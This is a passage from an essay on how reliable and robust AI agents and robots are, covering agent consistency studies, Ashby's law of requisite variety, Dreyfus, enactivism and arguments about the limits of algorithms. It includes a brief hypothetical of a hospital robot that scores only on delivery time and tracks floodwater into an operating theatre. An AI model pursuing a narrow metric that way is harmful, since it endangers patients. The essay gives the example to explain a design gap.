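Agents seem to succeed less often in ordinary work than on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the benchmark badly overstates what agents can do. The comparison isn't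 quite fair, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, while work inside a company depends on context and on goals that are hard to score. For the same reason, a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't imply that an agent can complete a 27-hour office job.

### The same task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency directly. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks: 165 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service cases, such as changing a flight booking. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, the task's consistency score is

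(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

Consistency was low for every model. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates, rose only slightly over two years, while accuracy improved greatly. The customer-service cases showed moderate gains and GAIA almost none. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

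The small models' consistency scores may reflect repeated failure, because the formula gives a full score to a model that fails a task every time. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score over very many runs falls from 0.64 to 0, although any user would prefer the improved model. Consistency may therefore have improved little partly because models now sometimes succeed at tasks they used to fail almost every time. The study also used only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

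In the robustness tests, most models did nearly as well as before when the team made a fifth of the tool calls fail or return errors, or changed the format of the data. Rewording the instruction while keeping its meaning caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. Testing only for broken tools would have missed this more common disturbance, since customers phrase their requests differently.

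Inconsistency matters more when nobody checks the work. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, independently each time. A programmer who can recognise a good answer and try up to five times will almost always get one, but a company that lets the agent handle five refunds unattended has only a 59% chance that all five are right. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that the agent fails every time, which made up a third of the tasks in METR's GPT-5 example.

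An agent could hand doubtful cases to a person if its confidence were lower when it was wrong. Newer models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate better than older models' did. But on GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in how well confidence separates successes from failures, and some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. A model that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 20% it got wrong.

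## Are the limits a matter of engineering or of principle?

Better training may yet teach agents to recognise the answers they get wrong. But some philosophers and biologists argue that machines also have limits that no training or redesign can remove. People in this dispute often confuse the question of whether a machine can be as robust as a person with the question of whether it can be robust to everything.

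### The case for engineering

On the engineering view, every known limit yields to more data, redundancy, adaptation or a better fallback. As an argument it has three premises:

1. Every known limit has a cause that engineers can identify, such as a missing sensor, a weakness shared by all the spare parts, or a condition absent from training.
2. Engineers have a remedy for each kind of cause.
3. The limits they meet in future will be of the same kinds.

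If all three are true, every limit will yield eventually.

Impressive results support the view that the limits are a matter of engineering. Von Neumann showed how to compute reliably with unreliable gates. Training with stuck touch sensors made a robot hand far better at turning two balls, and training in many homes prepared a household robot for unfamiliar rooms.

The view that the limits are a matter of engineering assumes that future limits will resemble the known ones, which is doubtful. Engineers usually learn of a limit from a failure, so their past successes mostly show that they can repair a weakness after it has appeared. A machine in an unforeseen situation needs the remedy already in place. The engineering view therefore depends on whether protecting machines against the disturbances engineers have listed also protects them against others.

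Training against listed disturbances sometimes protects against unlisted ones. J-PARC, the correction module trained only on locked joints, also helped a little when friction stiffened a joint, which needs similar corrections. But training on altered camera images did not protect robot arms against a calibration error that rotated their movements, which has little in common with a changed image. Protection seems to carry over when the new disturbance produces similar readings to a listed one and requires a similar response. The flooded corridor does not meet this condition because it looks dry to a range sensor.

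Such tests are also biased, because they include only disturbances that the testers thought of. The policy's training left out the friction, but the testers knew to try it. Disturbances that nobody thought of can appear only in real use, where the record is worse. Waymo's cars, for example, kept entering closed freeway lanes after an update meant to prevent it. It is reasonable to expect engineers to keep fixing such failures, but not to expect that they will eventually fix them all.

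### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) derived a limit on every regulator, meaning anything that acts to keep an outcome acceptable despite disturbances. He presented it as a game played on a table of letters. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row. Player R, for regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. R wins if the letter where the row and column meet is an *a*.

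| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can always win here by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without column γ, R would have no winning answer to 3.

No letter occurs twice in any column of this table. Take a larger table of the same kind, with r rows and c columns. Each letter can occur at most c times in it, once per column, and R ends up with one letter for each of the r rows. Whatever the strategy, R therefore gets at least

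r / c

different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, there are at least three outcomes, and R can force an *a* against at most three of the nine disturbances. To hold the outcome constant, R needs as many responses as there are disturbances. This is the law of requisite variety.

Ashby pointed out that no new device can overturn the law, because it concerns how letters can be arranged in a table, not how machines work. But the law assumes that every disturbance needs its own response. If one response can turn as many as k disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum falls to r / (c × k).

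One of his exercises shows how much this matters. A butler expects a guest, who may be Mr A (who drinks only sherry or wine), Mrs B (only gin or brandy) or Mr C (only red wine, brandy or sherry). The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two bottles are enough for all three possible guests, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn accordingly reject a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances. Their example is a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment using just two actions, moving at random more often or less often.

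The hospital robot rarely lacks responses. If each of its two wheels has ten speeds and gets ten commands a second, the robot has 10²⁰ possible sequences of movement in one second. A safe stop also works against many different disturbances. Engineers can also change the table by changing the robot's design. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blunts all kinds of blows, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to see each thrust coming. Mounting the robot's motors higher works like the shell, because it protects them from water whether or not the robot detects any.

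Information is often scarcer than responses. R sees D's move before answering. If the butler had to pour the drink before opening the door, no bottle in the cellar would suit all three guests. A robot with only a range sensor has the same problem at the flooded corridor. Ashby proved a version of the law for this case too, showing that the information reaching a regulator limits how much disturbance it can remove. The robot cannot overcome this limit by learning, but a camera pointed at the floor would supply the missing information.

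A learning machine can fill in the table by finding out which response suits which disturbance. This works only if the world has regularities, which Ashby called constraints. A rat can learn a maze only if the maze stays the same from one day to the next. Conant and Ashby later concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. Under the law, a learner can therefore handle a situation that nobody listed, if it fits a pattern the learner has already found.

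Ashby noted that most disturbances are repetitive. The cough reflex, for example, clears dust many times over a lifetime. As a rare exception, he described an observatory preparing for a supernova. The director is unlikely to see another, so has to work out the plan in advance. A robot is in a worse position if its first flood destroys it, since it can't even learn from its mistake.

### Dreyfus on relevance

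The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that no set of rules can capture what is relevant in a situation. Froese (2007) sets out his argument, which draws on Martin Heidegger, in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*. "Facts and rules are, by themselves, meaningless," Dreyfus wrote, so the programmer must add which of them are relevant. But "a wet floor matters when driving" is just another fact, and the program needs a further rule for when that fact applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus used this regress to explain why rule-based programs kept running into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which effects of an action matter.

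A trained network escapes the regress because it doesn't store relevance as a further fact. Suppose the small network from the glass-door example takes into account not only the clear distance x but also the darkness d of the floor, which runs from 0 for a dry floor to 1 for murky water:

score = 2(x − 1) + w × d

The robot drives if the score is positive. If the training examples include floods where the right action was to stop, training might set w to −10. With 4 metres of clear distance, the score is then 6 on a dry floor and −4 in a flood. The floor's darkness changes what the robot does, even though nobody wrote a rule about the floor.

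If every floor in training was dry, d was always 0 and w never affected an answer, so training leaves w at its random starting value, say −0.1. The score in the flood is then 5.9, which gives a 99.7% probability of "drive". For a learner, Dreyfus's problem therefore becomes one of generalisation. The network can learn what is relevant only if something in its examples, or an assumption built into its design, connects the new situation to the right response.

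Dreyfus was also sceptical of robots that learn by acting in the world. According to *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009), he thought that such a robot would need a detailed description of a human body and human motives before things could be significant for it as they are for people, and that this was hopeless. Recent results suggest that robots can acquire at least the behaviour more easily. Figure's household robot owed nearly all its success to training on videos of daily life. The videos show what people pick up, avoid and put away, so a network can learn a good deal about what matters to them without anyone describing it.

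Someone who agrees with Dreyfus can answer that nothing has become significant for the robot itself. Froese thinks argument can't resolve this dispute, because each side starts from assumptions that the other can reject, so he looks to experiments instead. Programs that learn have performed far better outside simplified settings than programs that follow rules, but their performance doesn't settle whether anything matters to them.

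### Does a robot need a stake in its own survival?

Froese and Ziemke take up exactly this point. They belong to the enactive school, which traces the mind back to the activity by which a living body keeps itself alive. Following the researcher Ezequiel Di Paolo and the philosopher Hans Jonas, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Something can matter to a system only if the system has goals of its own.
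2. A system has goals of its own only if it must keep acting in order to exist.
3. Present robots exist whether they act or not.

It follows that nothing matters to present-day robots. Jonas compared a target-seeking torpedo, which exists whether or not it is running, with an animal, which dies if its metabolism stops. Froese and Ziemke argue that giving a robot an input called "hunger" makes no difference, because the name means something only to the designer. They make no exception for EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes digesting biomass, because its need to find food still came from outside rather than from its own activity.

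They concede that the link between metabolism and a meaningful point of view does not follow by strict logic, and that lacking such a point of view "might not be relevant" from an engineering perspective. Their conclusion implies a limit on robustness only with the further premise that a machine to which nothing matters will cope badly with trouble.

Froese and Ziemke expect a practical benefit from machines that produce and maintain themselves. A thermostat keeps the temperature of a water tank steady but does not maintain itself. An organism also maintains the parts that do the maintaining, a property they call holistic robustness. This property would be valuable in machines because three voting computers have a shorter mean life than a single one if nobody replaces the first to fail, whereas a body replaces many of its own damaged cells.

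But the benefit comes from self-repair, and nobody has shown that self-repair requires caring about the result. Until machines can repair themselves, technicians can replace their parts. A stake in survival also doesn't give a machine the information or abilities it needs to survive. Ashby remarked that it is extremely common for organisms to die because they cannot regulate their surroundings.

### The robot with reversed sensors

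In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo tested a simpler idea taken from living things, that inner stability can drive adaptation. His simulated robot, with a light sensor on each side, had to approach a series of lamps. He produced its neural network by artificial evolution, using a program that varied many networks and kept the best over many generations. Selection favoured robots that reached the lamps and kept the activity of their neurons within a middle range. Whenever a neuron left that range, a built-in rule changed the strength of its incoming connections.

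Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which reverses every correction. In the corridor robot's feedback loop, each step multiplied the error by (1 − k). With the corrections reversed, each step multiplies it by (1 + k), so at k = 0.5 an error of 8 cm grows to 12, 18 and then 27 cm. Lowering the gain k only slows the growth, so the loop has to reverse its response to shrink the error.

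At first the robots could no longer approach the light. In most cases this also drove neurons out of their range, and the rule began to alter the connections. After a long period of failure, some of the robots steered towards the light again. Robots also recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Evolution had not exposed them to any of these disruptions, yet they adapted, much as people gradually adjust to goggles that distort their vision even though their ancestors never wore them.

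The robots recovered without having a stake in their own continuation, which counts against the premise that recovery requires one. But the method is unreliable, because the rule stops changing the connections once the neurons return to their normal range, even if the robot still doesn't reach the light. Froese and Ziemke argue that this happens because the range comes from outside, so its link to successful behaviour is largely arbitrary. A designer can strengthen the link by making the robot monitor its performance on the task, as the damaged six-legged robot did when it measured its own walking speed.

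The machine must still choose a repair. Froese and Ziemke quote David Kirsh's objection that the same failure can require different fixes. If the hospital robot's wheels stop turning, it may be stuck on a door sill and need more power, or it may be pressing against a patient's bed and need less. Blind trial and error also becomes much slower when a repair depends on more connections. Random changes take two tries on average to find a repair that depends on the sign of one connection, but about a million if it depends on the signs of twenty at once.

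The same approach has helped real robots. Urzelai and Floreano evolved rules by which a network adjusts its own connections while the robot moves. These networks adapted when moved from simulation to a real robot, and from one robot to another of a different size, while the performance of networks with fixed connections fell significantly.

### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the most direct argument that algorithms are limited in principle, concluding that some behaviour of organisms is beyond any computer program. An engine block is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, or deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts. The authors argue that an algorithm only draws conclusions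 within categories its designers supplied, explicitly or implicitly. It therefore can't discover a use outside those categories, whereas organisms do this all the time.

They apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut with an engine block it has so far used as a paperweight. By moving about at random, the robot might find that the block is hard and has sharp edges. But it cannot tell that this discovery is useful and that pushing the block to the left is not. If the task takes several such steps and none brings visible progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

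One reply is that a learner need not work from a list of uses. Anything a robot arm does with an engine block is a sequence of joint movements. If each of seven joints can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still at each step, ten steps allow about 2.5 × 10³³ sequences. A program can generate any of these without a category for "nutcracker". No robot could try them all, so the obstacle is the size of the search.

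Roli and colleagues are right that the search can be hopeless without signs of progress. Suppose opening the coconut takes three steps, and a random try gets each of them right one time in a hundred. If the robot can detect when each step has succeeded, it needs about 300 tries on average. If it can only detect whether all three have succeeded, it needs a million. But experience with other objects can supply signs of progress. A network trained on videos of people breaking things with stones may favour a hard, heavy object with an edge.

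They anticipate this reply. A deep-learning system, they write, finds only correlations among variables defined by an external model of the data and optimises a measure of success that its designers chose. On this view, finding a use doesn't count as discovery if it was already implicit in what the robot started with. That makes the claim very hard to test, because critics can describe anything a program finds as implicit in its data and design. By the same standard, a person who has cracked nuts with a stone doesn't discover anything by cracking them with an engine block.

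Even if no program finds every use, it also doesn't follow that there are uses only organisms can find, because one program may find a use that another misses. People miss uses too, and this doesn't mean they can't improvise.

Their other reason for separating organisms from algorithms is that an algorithm's output depends entirely on its input and not on a history of its own. A commenter in the *LessWrong* discussion thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a trained model's weights are such a history. This is only a forum comment, but the point is fair. Two robots with different training can respond differently to the same camera image, and a policy with memory can respond differently to the same image depending on what happened earlier.

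Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, emphasises goals instead, arguing that living systems can set their own because they manufacture themselves, while algorithms can't. For most purposes, machines don't need this ability. A hospital that wants medicines delivered, for example, has no use for a robot that chooses a different goal.

Goals do matter when the designers' measure of success leaves something out. Suppose the robot has waterproof motors and scores points only for deliveries on time. It may drive through the flood and trail dirty water into the operating theatre. A nurse would see the problem at once, even if nobody had ever mentioned it. The measure of success omits cleanliness, so testing more disturbances with the same measure won't reveal the problem. The robot needs information about what people care about, though it doesn't need to care about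 those things itself.

Roli and colleagues accept that algorithms will remain adequate for many purposes. They compare their result to Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, which has had little effect on ordinary work with numbers. They add that engineers can always extend a program to cover a new case, but will never cover every case. This is close to the engineering view, except that they think the work never ends.

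### As robust as a person, or robust to everything?

People, the usual standard in these arguments, also freeze and make mistakes. In one of Ashby's exercises, a car's back wheels are skidding. The driver faces two disturbances (the tail slides left or right) and has two responses (steer left or right), which is all the variety Ashby's law requires. A learner in a first skid may still steer the wrong way or do nothing. The students who independently wrote the missile-launch program often made the same mistakes as each other.

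Whether machines can match people depends on the conditions. On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The π0.7 model folded shirts with an unfamiliar robot about as reliably as expert operators did. But a Waymo car mishandled a traffic break, which a person seeing one for the first time handled correctly. People seem to have the greatest advantage in rare situations that they can work out from general knowledge of what others are doing and why.

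None of these arguments shows that a machine could not have this advantage. People have limited senses and a limited range of movements, so Ashby's law applies to them too, and it does not prevent their robustness. Roli and colleagues' conclusion, if correct, would limit programs but not every machine. They mention robots built from living cells as a possible way around the limit.

A more practical sign of a barrier would be success on unfamiliar tasks levelling off well below the human level. There is no clear sign of this yet. On LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, π0.5 nearly always failed, but a reasoning model from the following year succeeded more than half the time. However, two models are too few to show a trend, and both results come from simulation.

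Robustness to everything is impossible for machines and people alike. If D contains every conceivable disturbance, it includes the locked fire door, and the worst-case score is zero. Suppose instead that D contains only situations in which some action would succeed. Two of them may still produce identical readings and require opposite actions. A robot that drives on with probability p then succeeds with probability p in one and 1 − p in the other, so

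worst case = the smaller of p and 1 − p

which can't exceed one half. A third action that is acceptable in both situations, such as pausing to call for help, removes this limit. But pausing can itself be the mistake, as it is for a car in front of a fire engine.

A better sensor can also remove the limit for a particular pair of situations. People can't smell carbon monoxide, so a nurse who walks into a room full of it gets no warning, just as a range sensor gives no warning of a flood. A cheap detector on the wall solves the problem, but people had to know about the gas before they could build one.
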